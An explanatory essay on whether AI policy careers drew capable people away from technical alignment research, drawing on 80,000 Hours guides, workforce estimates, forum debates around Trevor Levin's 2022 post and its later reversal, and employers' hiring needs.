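# The worry that AI policy careers drew talent away from alignment research

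## What a talent drain from alignment to policy would mean

Around 2017, career advisers and funders concerned with risks from advanced AI began to urge people to work on AI governance (the rules, institutions and incentives that shape how AI develops) as well as technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. Some people feared a talent drain, in which policy careers would absorb capable people who would otherwise have done useful alignment research. Whether that happened, and whether it did harm, depends on the abilities of a fairly small number of people and the jobs open to them.

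### What the two kinds of work involve

Dewey (2017), then the programme officer for advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, divided the dangers of AI into misalignment risks, which depend on whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, and strategic risks, which depend on how influential actors will respond to powerful AI. Alignment researchers work on misalignment, while policy workers deal mostly with strategic risks, though some of their proposals aim to make developers take misalignment seriously.

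Alignment researchers work as scientists or engineers at AI companies, universities and non-profits. According to 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research*, empirical researchers spend much of their time programming. They devise and run tests of whether existing models behave safely, then try out ways to fix what goes wrong. One of the guide's examples is a paper on finding latent knowledge, or what a language model has learned, in the model's internal workings without human supervision. A reliable method of this kind would let researchers compare what a system tells its user with what it has learned, and so catch some falsehoods. Theoretical research offers fewer jobs and involves proving theorems and building mathematical frameworks for systems that do not exist yet. Employers set a high bar for both kinds of research. In a hiring post that 80,000 Hours quotes, Google DeepMind's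 safety team suggested a rough test for engineers, which was whether they could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours.

Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, published by 80,000 Hours in 2017, defines AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI" and divides the jobs into direct research, work inside governments and companies, advocacy, and recruitment. A policy researcher at a think tank studies a question, such as whether a government should restrict exports of AI chips, and writes proposals for officials. An official consults interested parties, negotiates with colleagues over what is feasible, and puts the result into effect. For such jobs in Washington, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* rates political and relationship-building skills as important as subject expertise.

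The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, is the main example in 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*. It began working on AI export controls, data protection and cybersecurity in 2019, when most policymakers were not thinking about AI. Once AI progress sped up, CSET researchers testified to Congress on how useful hardware export controls might be, and the centre's founding director went on to advise the president on technology and national security. 80,000 Hours chose CSET in hindsight, as an example of success. In the same guide, 80,000 Hours reports several experts' warning that much governance research may prove useless, and adds that even when a policy passes, it is usually hard to know whether a particular study made a difference.

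AI policy and alignment research recruit partly from the same pool. In *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a career review for 80,000 Hours, Todd (2021) ranked machine learning first among graduate subjects for people entering AI policy, provided they could get into a top-ten computer science school. In its guide to technical research, 80,000 Hours treats the ability to get into a top-ten machine-learning PhD as a sign that someone is on track to lead alignment projects. The worry about a drain is most plausible for students who met that standard, because both kinds of advice were aimed at them.

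### Advisers, funders and the scarce resource

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on careers with large social benefit. It belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and many early entrants to both alignment and AI policy came from that movement. Since 2016, 80,000 Hours has considered risks from AI the world's most pressing problem. It discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds a large share of AI safety and governance work, so it is hard to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the money. The MATS fellowship pairs newcomers with mentors in alignment, security and governance, and its staff report on what employers in those fields want.

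People who plan careers and grants in these circles describe a field as funding-constrained or talent-constrained. In a funding-constrained field, there isn't enough money for all the capable people with sound projects, so when one leaves, the salary goes to the next in line and little is lost. In a talent-constrained field, there aren't enough such people to use the available money, so a departure leaves a gap. 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, an undated advertisement for a new adviser, describes the second situation: funders in effective altruism had over $40 billion to allocate, and the difficulty was turning it into results.

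The drain argument holds only if alignment research was at least partly limited by a lack of talent. But a field can need talent and still turn applicants away if it has too few people to supervise them. 80,000 Hours reports a strong need for skilled researchers and engineers in technical safety, and also says that a shortage of managers makes the jobs difficult to get.

### How small both fields were

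At the end of 2016 the main technical groups had about a dozen researchers between them, not counting academic grant-holders. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the AI Impacts site, listed seven research fellows at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the largest group, and three or four full-time equivalents at Google DeepMind, though the DeepMind figure was based on anecdotal information about hiring. OpenAI and Google Brain probably had between 0.5 and 1.5. The post put total spending on AI safety at $1.75 million in 2014 and about $6.6 million in 2016, which is consistent with the "well under $10 million a year" in 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016). Total spending doubled in 2016, while budgets for AI strategy grew by only about 20 per cent. The post also warned that slow hiring at new academic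 centres would hold back spending in 2017, a sign of a talent constraint.

Todd estimated that "perhaps" 20 to 50 full-time researchers worked on technical AI safety, while only a handful worked on strategic questions or on AI policy with a long-term perspective. The handful excludes people who worked on nearer-term issues such as regulating self-driving cars. Todd's estimate is consistent with Brundage's earlier guess that less than a tenth of all AI policy work concerned highly capable future systems.

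Todd's figure of 20 to 50 probably describes the late 2010s. He posted the review in November 2021, but its text calls CSET, which had been at work since 2019, a new think tank. 80,000 Hours' own estimate for 2022 was about 300 people working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. Some of the gap may come from counting different things, but the field is unlikely to have grown sixfold or more in a year. Technical and non-technical work have both grown a good deal since then. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022, and about 600 and 500 in 2025.

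In a field of 20 to 50 alignment researchers, each person is 2 to 5 per cent of the total, and losing ten would remove between a fifth and a half of the field. Todd thought that policy positions, as opposed to policy research posts, could absorb hundreds of people. If even a modest share of those hundreds had come from the pool of likely alignment researchers, the alignment field would have been noticeably smaller than it could have been. But one recruit also added proportionally more to the handful of long-term policy specialists than to the few dozen alignment researchers, which is an argument for policy careers.

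### What must be true for the drain to have done harm

Four things must all hold, and different evidence bears on each.

A talent drain would mean that advice, money or prestige changed what people chose. An article praising government careers did not draw someone away from alignment research if they had already settled on government before reading it. 80,000 Hours (2018), in *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research*, put AI policy and strategy at the top of its ten "priority paths", directly above AI safety technical research. But a place on a list doesn't measure influence, and the advisers also sent people toward technical work. The *AI safety researcher career review* mentions more than 100 people advised on that path. The section "Whether career advice and funding steered people toward policy" covers the evidence on influence.

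A talent drain requires that the people whom the advice or money moved would otherwise have done good alignment research. What a person would have done without the advice, grant or job (the counterfactual) can vary widely, as careers that 80,000 Hours held up as examples show. Helen Toner worked in consulting, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell and at Open Philanthropy, before she joined CSET. Ben Garfinkel studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale before he went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute then at Oxford. Brundage told Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, that he had come from energy policy. Of the three, only Garfinkel had the sort of mathematical training from which theoretical alignment research recruits, and we can't tell from his record whether he would have gone into that field or done well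 in it. The sections "The reply that the two fields use different people" and "Where people went as the two fields grew" discuss this question.

A talent drain requires that alignment research had room for the people who chose policy. Economists and career advisers call this room absorptive capacity, the number of newcomers a field can employ, supervise and put to good use in a given period. If every post already had several strong applicants, then a would-be researcher who chose policy left the post to somebody else, and the loss was only the difference in quality between the two. If nobody was free to supervise one more person, there may have been no loss at all. The same doesn't apply to someone who could have worked without supervision or supervised others, since losing one potential manager might leave several juniors without a place. "Whether alignment research could have taken in more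 people" covers the hiring evidence.

The lost research must have been worth more than the policy work that replaced it. This is the hardest condition to test, partly because the value of each kind of work depends on the other. In his interview with Wiblin, Brundage said that research on avoiding particular safety failures had begun to succeed, but fewer people had asked how to give developers a reason to use the results. He suggested that a developer could accept safety monitoring and agreed practices in return for access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power. If he was right, a person who left alignment for policy may have made the remaining researchers' work more valuable. But such a scheme needs sound tests and safe methods, which come from technical research. "The case that policy was the more neglected field" covers the arguments over this comparison, and "A worked estimate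 of the cost" gives a numerical estimate.

Even a large flow of people into AI policy can mean only a small drain from alignment, because the drain counts only those who were swayed by advice or money, would otherwise have done good alignment research, and would have found room in the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people entered AI policy and that advice or money tipped 50 of them. If a fifth of those 50 would otherwise have done good alignment research, and the field had room for half of that fifth, the drain is five researchers. Five is under 2 per cent of a field of 300, but between 10 and 25 per cent of a field of 20 to 50. The field's size when people moved therefore matters almost as much as how many moved.

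### Two claims that resemble the drain

A person can believe that too few people work on alignment without believing that policy careers drew talent away from it. 80,000 Hours called technical safety highly neglected, based on its estimate that 300 people worked on it, and still recommended policy careers. A field may be short of researchers because most machine-learning scientists have never considered it, because it has too few managers, or because the work is hard and uncertain, and none of these causes involves policy recruitment. The obvious way to address a general shortage is to recruit from the far larger world of software and machine learning, where 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety in less than a year. If there is a drain, the step is to change the advice given to people who could do either job.

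The drain claim can be true even if policy work is useful. It compares the value of two uses of the same person's time, so someone who admires CSET's work on export controls can still think that a particular young mathematician should have stayed in research. Someone who believes policy work achieves nothing would rank alignment research above it, but that would leave open whether anyone was steered into policy, whether they could have done alignment research, and whether the field had a place for them. People also doubt the usefulness of alignment research. 80,000 Hours tells prospective alignment researchers that whatever they work on, they will probably find at least some people in the field who think it useless.

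## The case that policy careers took people alignment research needed

The fullest public argument that alignment research was missing people it needed came from Trevor Levin, who was planning a career in governance and spending the summer of 2022 at the Centre for the Governance of AI. His Effective Altruism Forum post of 30 June, *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, 2022), urged young effective altruists (EAs) to try technical work before they settled on anything else. In a footnote, he said he had chosen policy because he found it very interesting, was good at writing and talking, and held US citizenship. He judged that these had not been good enough reasons to skip trying technical work.

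Levin claimed that many people who seemed able to do alignment research had never seriously tried it and had no plans to, and that some of them were drifting into policy and philosophy instead. He didn't accuse anyone of poaching researchers. The worry about a drain is strongest as Levin put it, because it requires only that a few very good people were among those who drifted.

### Trying the most valuable path first

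Levin estimated that 100 to 200 people did technical safety research full time, and he expected the number to stay below 1,000 for a few years. Later headcounts support that prediction. His starting figure was rough because he pieced it together from older counts, and a commenter objected that an incomplete tally two years earlier had already reached 300. Levin thought that tally was inflated because it included 40 people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose website listed nine research staff, and 34 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he counted four in the safety research group. The commenter then guessed 350 full-time equivalents, which is close to the 80,000 Hours estimate for that year.

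Levin then argued that people should start with the career that would do the most good if they turned out to be very good at it, and move on to the next best only on good evidence. Careers differ enormously in how much good they do, and people can't tell whether they would be very good at something until they try it. Levin put alignment research first because AI could be extremely powerful and so few people were working on how to make it do what we want. People who might excel at policy or philosophy tend to be good general reasoners, so they have some chance of being good at alignment too, and even a small chance of being very good at it would justify an attempt.

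The ranking also rests on his claim that policy work, community-building and operations can matter a great deal, but only if technical researchers solve the problem at some point. If a large share of effort goes elsewhere, he wrote, that "seems likely to be a misallocation of resources". In the comments he said he thought it very unlikely that policy could permanently stop anyone from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Governments could improve the odds that a solution arrived in time, but someone would still have to find it.

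The attempt he had in mind was a small commitment of a few months of reading, an introductory course, or writing up existing research more clearly, and anyone who was bored and miserable could stop at once. In an appendix, Aaron Scher suggested a shorter first test of at least six hours on the open problem of getting a system to reveal what it has learned. He suggested that people who found those hours among the worst of their week should perhaps look elsewhere.

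Levin thought people could probably skip the trial if they had studied reasonably hard for the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and still scored below 700. The same applied to people who had been promoted rapidly in a competitive policy job, or who had worked on a long project with little feedback and hated it for that reason. Levin did not accept thinking of oneself as "a people person" as a reason to skip it.

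Levin was about 90 per cent confident that more effective altruists should plan on technical research than did so at the time, but only about 70 per cent confident that more than half of those early in their careers should try it. The second figure was lower mainly because people disagreed about who is useful to the field. Some thought alignment needed a handful of geniuses like John von Neumann, and that merely brilliant people would get in the way and should work on governance. Others, including people at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, and the AI company Anthropic, thought that very good engineers and experimenters were important to progress. If the first group was right, alignment lost almost nothing when someone at the 99th percentile of ability chose a policy career. Levin thought the second group was likely enough to be right that such people should try technical research. A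 commenter asked whether anyone had studied how often solving past scientific problems had depended on a few extraordinary people, and nobody in the discussion could point to such a study.

### The arithmetic of a small contribution

Levin also argued that a person might do more good as a modest contributor to alignment than as a strong one in policy. Adding 0.01 per cent to the quality-adjusted work in alignment, he wrote, is worth more than adding 0.1 per cent to policy or philosophy if alignment research as a whole is more than ten times as valuable.

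The algebra is sound, but Levin did not estimate the ratio. "A worked estimate of the cost" tries some numbers. The percentages also don't show the sizes of the two fields. Because policy was so much smaller, the same person might add several times as much to it in percentage terms without being any better at the work. The comparison also treats a 1 per cent increase as equally useful whether a field is well staffed or nearly empty.

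### Why able people stayed away

Levin thought the shortage needed explaining, since many effective altruists agreed that AI was the most important problem and 80,000 Hours had strongly promoted technical careers for years. He attributed it to status and to how people compared themselves with others. The few hundred people doing alignment research were unusually visible within the movement, so newcomers overestimated their number. A student surrounded by them would conclude that alignment already had plenty of people "way smarter than me", but would feel able to keep up in discussions of policy and philosophy. Levin suspected that sometimes the people who seemed smarter had only mastered a vocabulary the student could learn in a couple of weeks.

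People then spent their time on whatever they already did better than those around them, probably to protect their standing and self-esteem. Levin thought high-achieving students mostly chose careers for social and emotional reasons and responded strongly to status. He considered this a bad way to choose a career for improving the world, and he hoped his readers' egos could survive having lower status.

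Policy also offered a clearer path to promotion, which he discussed only in footnotes. He modelled a policy career as about four promotions in 20 years, each roughly tripling a person's impact. Most of the impact would then come late, and he estimated that starting a year later would reduce the lifetime total by 10 to 20 per cent. Someone who believed that would be reluctant to spend a year finding out whether they were good at alignment research.

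Todd, who had recommended AI policy careers for 80,000 Hours, replied that the figure was too high because it was based on powerful AI arriving in exactly 20 years. He assumed instead that it had a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, and that a person's productivity would grow by 30 per cent a year up to a hundred times its starting level. Under these assumptions, a year's delay reduced a person's expected output by 6.6 per cent, so a year of exploration would be worthwhile if it led to a path about 7 per cent better. That supports Levin's advice to try alignment first, especially since he was asking most people to spend only a few months on it.

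People who are promoted quickly also learn early that they are doing well. Alignment researchers may work on a project for a long time before they find out whether it was any good, and Levin counted a dislike of such work as a fair reason to leave. He didn't say that quicker feedback drew people into policy, but it is a plausible part of the same explanation. An ambitious graduate who fears not being clever enough can get reassurance sooner from a good policy job than from a hard research problem.

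The evidence for this account is thin. Levin relied mostly on what he had seen among students and offered no survey of people who had considered alignment and chosen policy. The account also explains why people avoided alignment better than it explains why they chose policy. If nobody had recommended policy careers, a student who felt outclassed might have gone into philosophy or community-building, in which case the policy advice took nobody from alignment. Visible, admired researchers can also attract people as well as intimidate them. One commenter had heard that Redwood Research's second machine-learning bootcamp drew over 800 applicants for 40 places. Another, Robi Rahman, answered that many people were vaguely considering alignment but "not a lot of people actually working on alignment", which Levin called basically his whole post in one sentence. But applying to a bootcamp shows more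 than vague interest, and more than 20 applicants per place could equally mean that the field had too few places.

### The reply from policy

A commenter called Locke_USA, who had worked in policy for more than three years, gave the most detailed reply. Locke_USA guessed that only a few dozen people did relevant, high-quality applied AI policy work, not counting academic research on AI strategy, which mostly isn't meant to guide officials. Locke_USA argued that someone who could do either job shouldn't necessarily prefer being the 200th person in alignment to being the 25th in applied policy.

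By Levin's arithmetic, the 200th person adds 0.5 per cent to alignment and the 25th adds 4 per cent to policy, so for someone equally good at both, alignment is the better choice only if the whole field is worth more than eight times as much as applied policy. Locke_USA wasn't confident in the figure of 25, but doubted any count above 75. With 75 people in policy, alignment would need to be worth only about 2.7 times as much. Linch, another commenter, argued that so few people worked on problems affecting the long-run future that almost every such problem would look understaffed. If so, a shortage in alignment was a weak reason for taking people from policy.

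Locke_USA also thought the trial had large drawbacks for people headed for government. A computer science degree could help a policy career, but three months of private study in machine learning wouldn't, and it might do harm by leaving an odd gap or a link to a strange-looking organisation on a CV. In three years Locke_USA had never needed to tell useful safety research from useless research, and would have asked three to five trusted people if necessary. Locke_USA suggested that perhaps a quarter of AI policy people should learn the technical field in depth and the rest could rely on them. Levin replied that policy people still needed some way to judge whom to trust, and that it seemed easier to move from a technical job to policy than the reverse.

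Levin and Locke_USA disagreed most deeply over whether policy depends on alignment more than alignment depends on policy. Locke_USA agreed that preventing AI accidents would require technical solutions, but every relevant developer would also have to adopt them. Nuclear weapons safety measures had sometimes gone unused for decades after they were available. For deliberate misuse of powerful AI, Locke_USA argued, alignment research was neither necessary nor sufficient, while policy was at least necessary. One could therefore reverse Levin's argument and say that success depends on having thoughtful people in government.

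Levin answered with an argument he had heard from a "MIRI-type figure", a policy sceptic who had spoken to young people interested in government. The speaker had argued that leading companies want to build safe AI, make a lot of money and stay alive, so they will gladly use a proven method if someone gives them one. Locke_USA gave this view some weight but thought it assumed too much, since everyone would have to see the danger clearly, trust that the method wasn't sabotage by a rival, and have time to discuss it calmly. In an international crisis, a government might seize the technology and race ahead, particularly if the safe version was slower to deploy. Locke_USA thought it would be "naive and irresponsible" to stake the community's whole effort on the optimistic scenario. Levin agreed that he had "probably been over-anchoring on this model".

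That concession weakens the case for a ten-to-one ratio, because if each kind of work needs the other, it is hard to attribute nearly all the value to alignment.

Levin edited the post to reflect his concessions. He now wanted "the plurality" of early-career effective altruists to try alignment, instead of "most", and asked most policy professionals for "basic" familiarity with the technical field, instead of "fairly deep" familiarity. He dropped the advice that people seeking influence in government should spend months on technical study, and he added that being great at neglected research, at management or at influencing key decisions could outweigh the case for alignment. He kept his method of starting with the most valuable path and leaving it only on good evidence.

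### The reversal of May 2023

On 27 May 2023 Levin wrote that he no longer endorsed the post. He now thought most early-career effective altruists should try to contribute to AI governance through research, policy work, advocacy or something similar. He made exceptions for people with extraordinary talent for alignment research or a very strong personal fit for something else. His reasons were that extra effort on governance seemed more likely to achieve something than he had thought, and extra effort on alignment research less likely. He didn't say what evidence had changed his mind on either point.

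Levin stood by much of the reasoning, particularly the advice to choose the most important thing unless differences in fit clearly outweigh differences in importance. In less than a year, he had used nearly the same method to reach opposite advice because he had changed his estimate of which work could succeed. CEvans, a forum user, asked whether such a large, quick shift was a reason to spread people across several problems. Levin replied that he hadn't drawn much of a lesson from it. He thought anyone who had followed his earlier advice would still have used the time better than on almost anything except AI governance, even as preparation for a governance career.

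Levin still wanted the people most talented at alignment to work on it, so on both his earlier and later views it would be a loss if one of them went into policy. On his later view, losing a merely good researcher to policy is much less serious, and perhaps not a loss at all.

### Who else voiced the worry

Between 2016 and 2022, alignment researchers rarely complained explicitly on their forums that policy careers were taking people they needed. Levin came closest, but he was an aspiring policy worker, and his complaint was about a general reluctance to try alignment, which led some people to policy instead. Other statements from the period come close to the worry but don't quite express it.

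Linch made one of them in reply to *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 5 November 2022 under the name of Akash (2022). In the post, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez recalled that a few months earlier, when they met technical people who wanted to reduce the risk from AI, they had been "nearly always encouraging them" to work on the core problems of alignment. They now wanted more people to buy time, which means delaying dangerous AI so that researchers have longer to solve those problems.

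Linch replied the next day with a rough estimate of perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing AI capabilities. On a naive view, work to buy time was then 100 times less efficient on average than alignment research, so a person would need to be about 100 times better at it to justify the switch. The reasoning seems to be that one more alignment researcher adds a three-hundredth to alignment work, while cancelling out one capabilities researcher removes only a thirty-thousandth of capabilities work. Linch also strongly agreed with the post intuitively. The numbers are a good argument against trying to slow AI one researcher at a time, but a weaker one against a law or company policy that slows thousands of researchers at once.

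Other sceptics had a different complaint, that policy would fail. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post *Our current big stupid*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was still very pessimistic about AI policy in early 2023. He reportedly thought that anyone attempting it was hopelessly naive and should first try to ban gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous, to learn how hard policy is. He later changed his mind and began giving podcast interviews.

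Someone with this kind of pessimism would worry about a talent drain only if they expected alignment research to do better. Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky had once put the chance of catastrophe at about 50 per cent if people worked on alignment and 99 per cent if they sought a ban without it. On those figures, losing a researcher to policy would have been serious. A third commenter guessed that by early 2023 his estimate for alignment work was nearer 98 per cent. If that is right, Yudkowsky by then had little reason to think that a recruit would be much more useful in alignment than in policy.

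The post itself argued that people worried about AI had neglected policy. From 2013 to 2023, in its account, they had answered the question of how to stop dangerous AI with "research how to build AIs", had looked down on asking governments to ban it, and were unprepared when the public proved fairly open to regulation. One commenter defended putting research first on much the same grounds as Levin's first post, writing that policy is "fundamentally a short-term delaying advantage" because somebody will build the technology eventually, and the time after that matters far more. If the post is right that the people most worried about AI put too little into policy for a decade, policy careers are unlikely to have caused a damaging loss of researchers.

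### Other places the talent may have gone

Some people in the movement agreed that AI work was missing its best people but didn't think policy had taken them. The claim came up in comments on a post by Gavin and Jan, *We can do better than argmax*, which criticised putting everything into whichever option ranks highest. Gavin and Jan argued that a community working together does better to spread its people over several options in proportion to its confidence in each. That advice conflicts with Levin's ladder if everyone starts at the same end.

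A commenter worried that readers would take the post as a reason for fewer people to work on alignment. The commenter thought too few effective altruists went into AI, because they underestimated the risk, found the work intimidating or disliked the culture around it. Many of the movement's clearest thinkers had gone into grantmaking, philosophy and general research on the long-term future, leaving too few of them working full time on AI. The commenter thought this was partly why the quality of thinking was poor in both governance and technical alignment. If so, both fields were losing people to those other kinds of work, and sending fewer people into policy wouldn't have brought them back.

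Another participant had the opposite impression, that whole areas of effective altruism were making slow progress because their best people kept leaving for alignment. Neither gave a count, and they may have been describing different circles of acquaintances. But if the second person was right, alignment was taking talented people from other causes while Levin feared it was failing to attract them.

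## The reply that the two fields use different people

One reply to Levin's worry is that alignment and policy employers look for different people. On this view, alignment researchers need mathematics, machine-learning engineering and a sense of which experiments are worth running, while policy workers need law, knowledge of institutions, clear writing and skill with people. If few people could do both jobs well, few of those who went into policy would have become useful alignment researchers.

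The reply holds only if people with an aptitude for one kind of work usually lack an aptitude for the other. A difference in skills does not show this, because the worry is mostly about people who have not yet trained for either job. Doctors and lawyers also have different skills, yet medical schools and law schools compete for many of the same able students.

### What each kind of employer looks for

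Alignment employers mostly test for technical skill, and much of it is easy to check. 80,000 Hours reports that a hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, write a complex new feature for a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Nearly all research leads have a PhD. Getting into a top-20 machine-learning PhD programme probably takes something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, accepted people with no research background for theoretical work. It looked for people who were creative, knew mathematics and computer science broadly, had experience with tasks like proving theorems, and had thought about the alignment problem for a long time.

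In his 2017 guide to policy careers, Brundage recommended some familiarity with many subjects, including political science, law, economics and security studies, and deep expertise in at least one. He asked for much less technical knowledge of AI than alignment employers do. He thought policy people should be able to hold their own in casual conversation with AI researchers at a conference, even if they couldn't write a research paper, and he suggested reading about three AI papers a week. He also thought books don't cover much of what policy workers need to know, such as who the key people are and which proposals have a chance, so he urged readers to take internships in or around government.

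*Some talent needs in AI governance* (Clarke, 2023) is based on interviews with a small number of people who were hiring. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, wanted researchers who knew one or two subjects very well, wrote clearly and could weigh different kinds of evidence. Clarke thought a science or engineering background was "definitely not necessary" for this work, though comfort with probability and statistics helped. Think tanks closer to government needed people who could quickly learn about subjects such as chip manufacturing and manage officials and companies with conflicting interests. Some governance teams at AI companies wanted staff whose main job would be to build agreement inside the company.

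Some requirements for policy jobs have nothing to do with ability. In its guide to US government work, 80,000 Hours notes that most federal roles require US citizenship and that some also require a security clearance. An alignment researcher from India can't take most of these jobs, however well suited to them. Many senior posts require or strongly favour a policy master's, a law degree or a relevant PhD. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring evidence from spring 2026, adds that people usually have to live in or near Washington to work on US policy, and in Brussels to work on EU policy.

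The two kinds of employer want more similar kinds of judgement. Safety researchers interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* mentioned machine learning and linear algebra, but also general skills such as research taste. MATS describes research taste as the ability to find promising directions, set the limits of a project and choose priorities without constant guidance. Clarke's interviewees described a closely related skill when they complained that some junior governance researchers had trouble breaking complex questions into useful parts. A mathematically trained student with good judgement could plausibly have learned either job. Levin thought so too, but none of these guides measures how often one person has both aptitudes.

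### What governance employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. He published the results as a summary of impressions, not a quantitative study. Most of the interviews concerned technical work, and he warned that the governance findings came from a smaller sample.

The governance employers said candidates most lacked knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, what powers regulators have or how policy gets made. They could learn part of this by reading, but they had to learn the rest, such as when a proposal is politically feasible and how to build relationships with both parties, from mentors and internships in government. MATS therefore recommended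 placing trainees in congressional offices, think tanks and agencies, which it considered far more valuable than having them write policy papers on their own.

The employers also said that social skills separated successful policy candidates from those who struggled despite strong analytical ability. The successful ones built relationships with people who disagreed with them, accepted partial wins and persisted through frustrating processes. This is the best evidence for the reply, because patience with politics is partly a matter of temperament, and some excellent researchers would be poor at policy work even after years in Washington.

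The rest of the findings support the reply less well. Employers complained about technically strong candidates, so such people were applying for governance jobs, and the two groups of applicants overlapped at least a little. But MATS trains mostly technical people, and the employers it knows may see more of them than other policy employers do. A young mathematician who doesn't know how a bill becomes law can also learn it on the job, as MATS recommends. Not knowing this makes them a weak candidate for a policy job now, but it is weak evidence of how good they would be after two years in a congressional office.

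In a reply to a comment on the report, Teichman wrote that employers wanted people who could turn high-level ideas into action inside government. Such people need technical knowledge, good judgement about organisations and the ability to explain things to non-specialists. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports, from unpublished data, a strong need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. An alignment researcher is unlikely to become an experienced political operator, but might well be able to combine the two kinds of knowledge.

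### Jobs that need both kinds of skill

The reply is weakest for technical governance, the work of designing and checking AI policies that depend on technical details. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* illustrates the need for technical expertise with the October 2022 American restrictions on chips above a performance threshold. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. Officials could have avoided this only if someone involved had known which specifications mattered and how easily a designer could change them. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical expertise in government, extends the argument to the whole policy process, from choosing priorities to enforcing the rules.

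According to 80,000 Hours, technical governance research requires many of the same skills as AI safety research. It recommends this work to people with technical backgrounds "even if they hadn't been considering governance as an option". In 2017, Brundage had already called moving from AI research into policy a "particularly exciting" path, because few people in policy had strong technical backgrounds and because someone might influence AI more by promoting solutions nationally or internationally than by working on individual technical projects.

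But most of these jobs require less skill than alignment research. 80,000 Hours says that Washington employers often highly value the knowledge of people with a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning, and that explaining a technical idea clearly often matters more than being at the research frontier. Many people with those degrees couldn't pass the tests that DeepMind and Anthropic suggested. So policy employers can fill many technical posts with people whom alignment employers would turn down, and alignment research loses little when they do.

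Model evaluation, in which researchers test whether an AI system has dangerous abilities or tendencies, shows a different kind of overlap. The 80,000 Hours technical guide gives the evaluation organisation METR as an example of safety research. Its *Technical governance* lists METR as a leading auditor and includes Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, among the non-profits that contribute to governance. METR grew out of a programme at the Alignment Research Center, the same organisation that was hiring theorists. An engineer who joins METR might count as a gain for alignment or a loss to policy, but the work is technical in either case, and it is misleading to count it as talent drained from alignment.

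The same is true of many technical staff at government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports having over 100 technical staff, including senior people who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When AISI advertised for its Model Transparency team, it sought expertise in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), alignment evaluations or related subjects, or broader experience of research on the most advanced language models. An AI company could use almost the same wording to recruit for its own alignment team. AISI's staff also work on other risks. In summer 2026, it was advertising for a technical programme manager to help its cyber and autonomous systems researchers deliver their projects and work with AI companies and government. That job requires organising and dealing with people as well as technical understanding, and a good alignment researcher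 might be a poor choice for it.

### How many such jobs there are

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of jobs that need both technical and policy skills. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws on every post and document on AI safety hiring that its author could find from about the previous three years, but reports finding surprisingly little current public information on governance employers. AISI's figure of over 100 is the best available starting point. That is about a sixth of the estimated technical safety workforce worldwide in 2025, but some of AISI's staff don't work on alignment and many may need no special knowledge of policy.

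Job boards give only a rough idea of the wider market. The number of AI jobs posted on 80,000 Hours' board rose during 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025, according to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025). By September 2025 the board had more than 300 AI safety roles, according to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025). *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analysed three years of the board's advertisements, about 1,200 a year, and found that employers who wanted research skills often also wanted others, such as management, software engineering, information security or policy. Jobs that combine research and policy are therefore not rare. But the totals include technical, policy and operational jobs, so they can't show how many posts an alignment researcher might have taken.

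Employers may also call jobs "technical" when they consist mainly of policy analysis. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised for a "Technical Governance Researcher" who would analyse AI policies, standards and proposals, help design policies and work with the people they affect. 80,000 Hours warns that some of these jobs involve more talking and writing about technical subjects than building anything. Someone who enjoys running experiments might not want such a job, even if they could do it well.

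Pay also discourages people who could do either job from choosing policy, since technical work usually pays more outside academia. 80,000 Hours puts the median pay of a San Francisco Bay Area software engineer in 2020 at $222,000, and says that leading AI companies often pay more and that many safety researchers earn competitive wages. People who chose policy anyway must have had other reasons, such as disliking research or believing that policy mattered more. Career advice could affect that belief.

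### Which policy jobs compete with alignment research

A later review by 80,000 Hours added auditing and evaluation, and international coordination, to the kinds of policy work in Brundage's guide. Alignment employers compete for staff much more with some of these kinds of work than with others.

The two fields compete very little for most congressional staff, lobbyists, advocates, diplomats and people who manage relationships inside AI companies. Those jobs depend on political experience, trust and often party ties, and people who do them well have usually shown few of the skills that alignment employers test. GovAI, in an advertisement for a *Talent Program Manager*, describes a course that teaches graduate students and professionals from law, economics, national security and public policy enough about AI to work on its governance. Very few of the course's students would otherwise have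 become alignment researchers.

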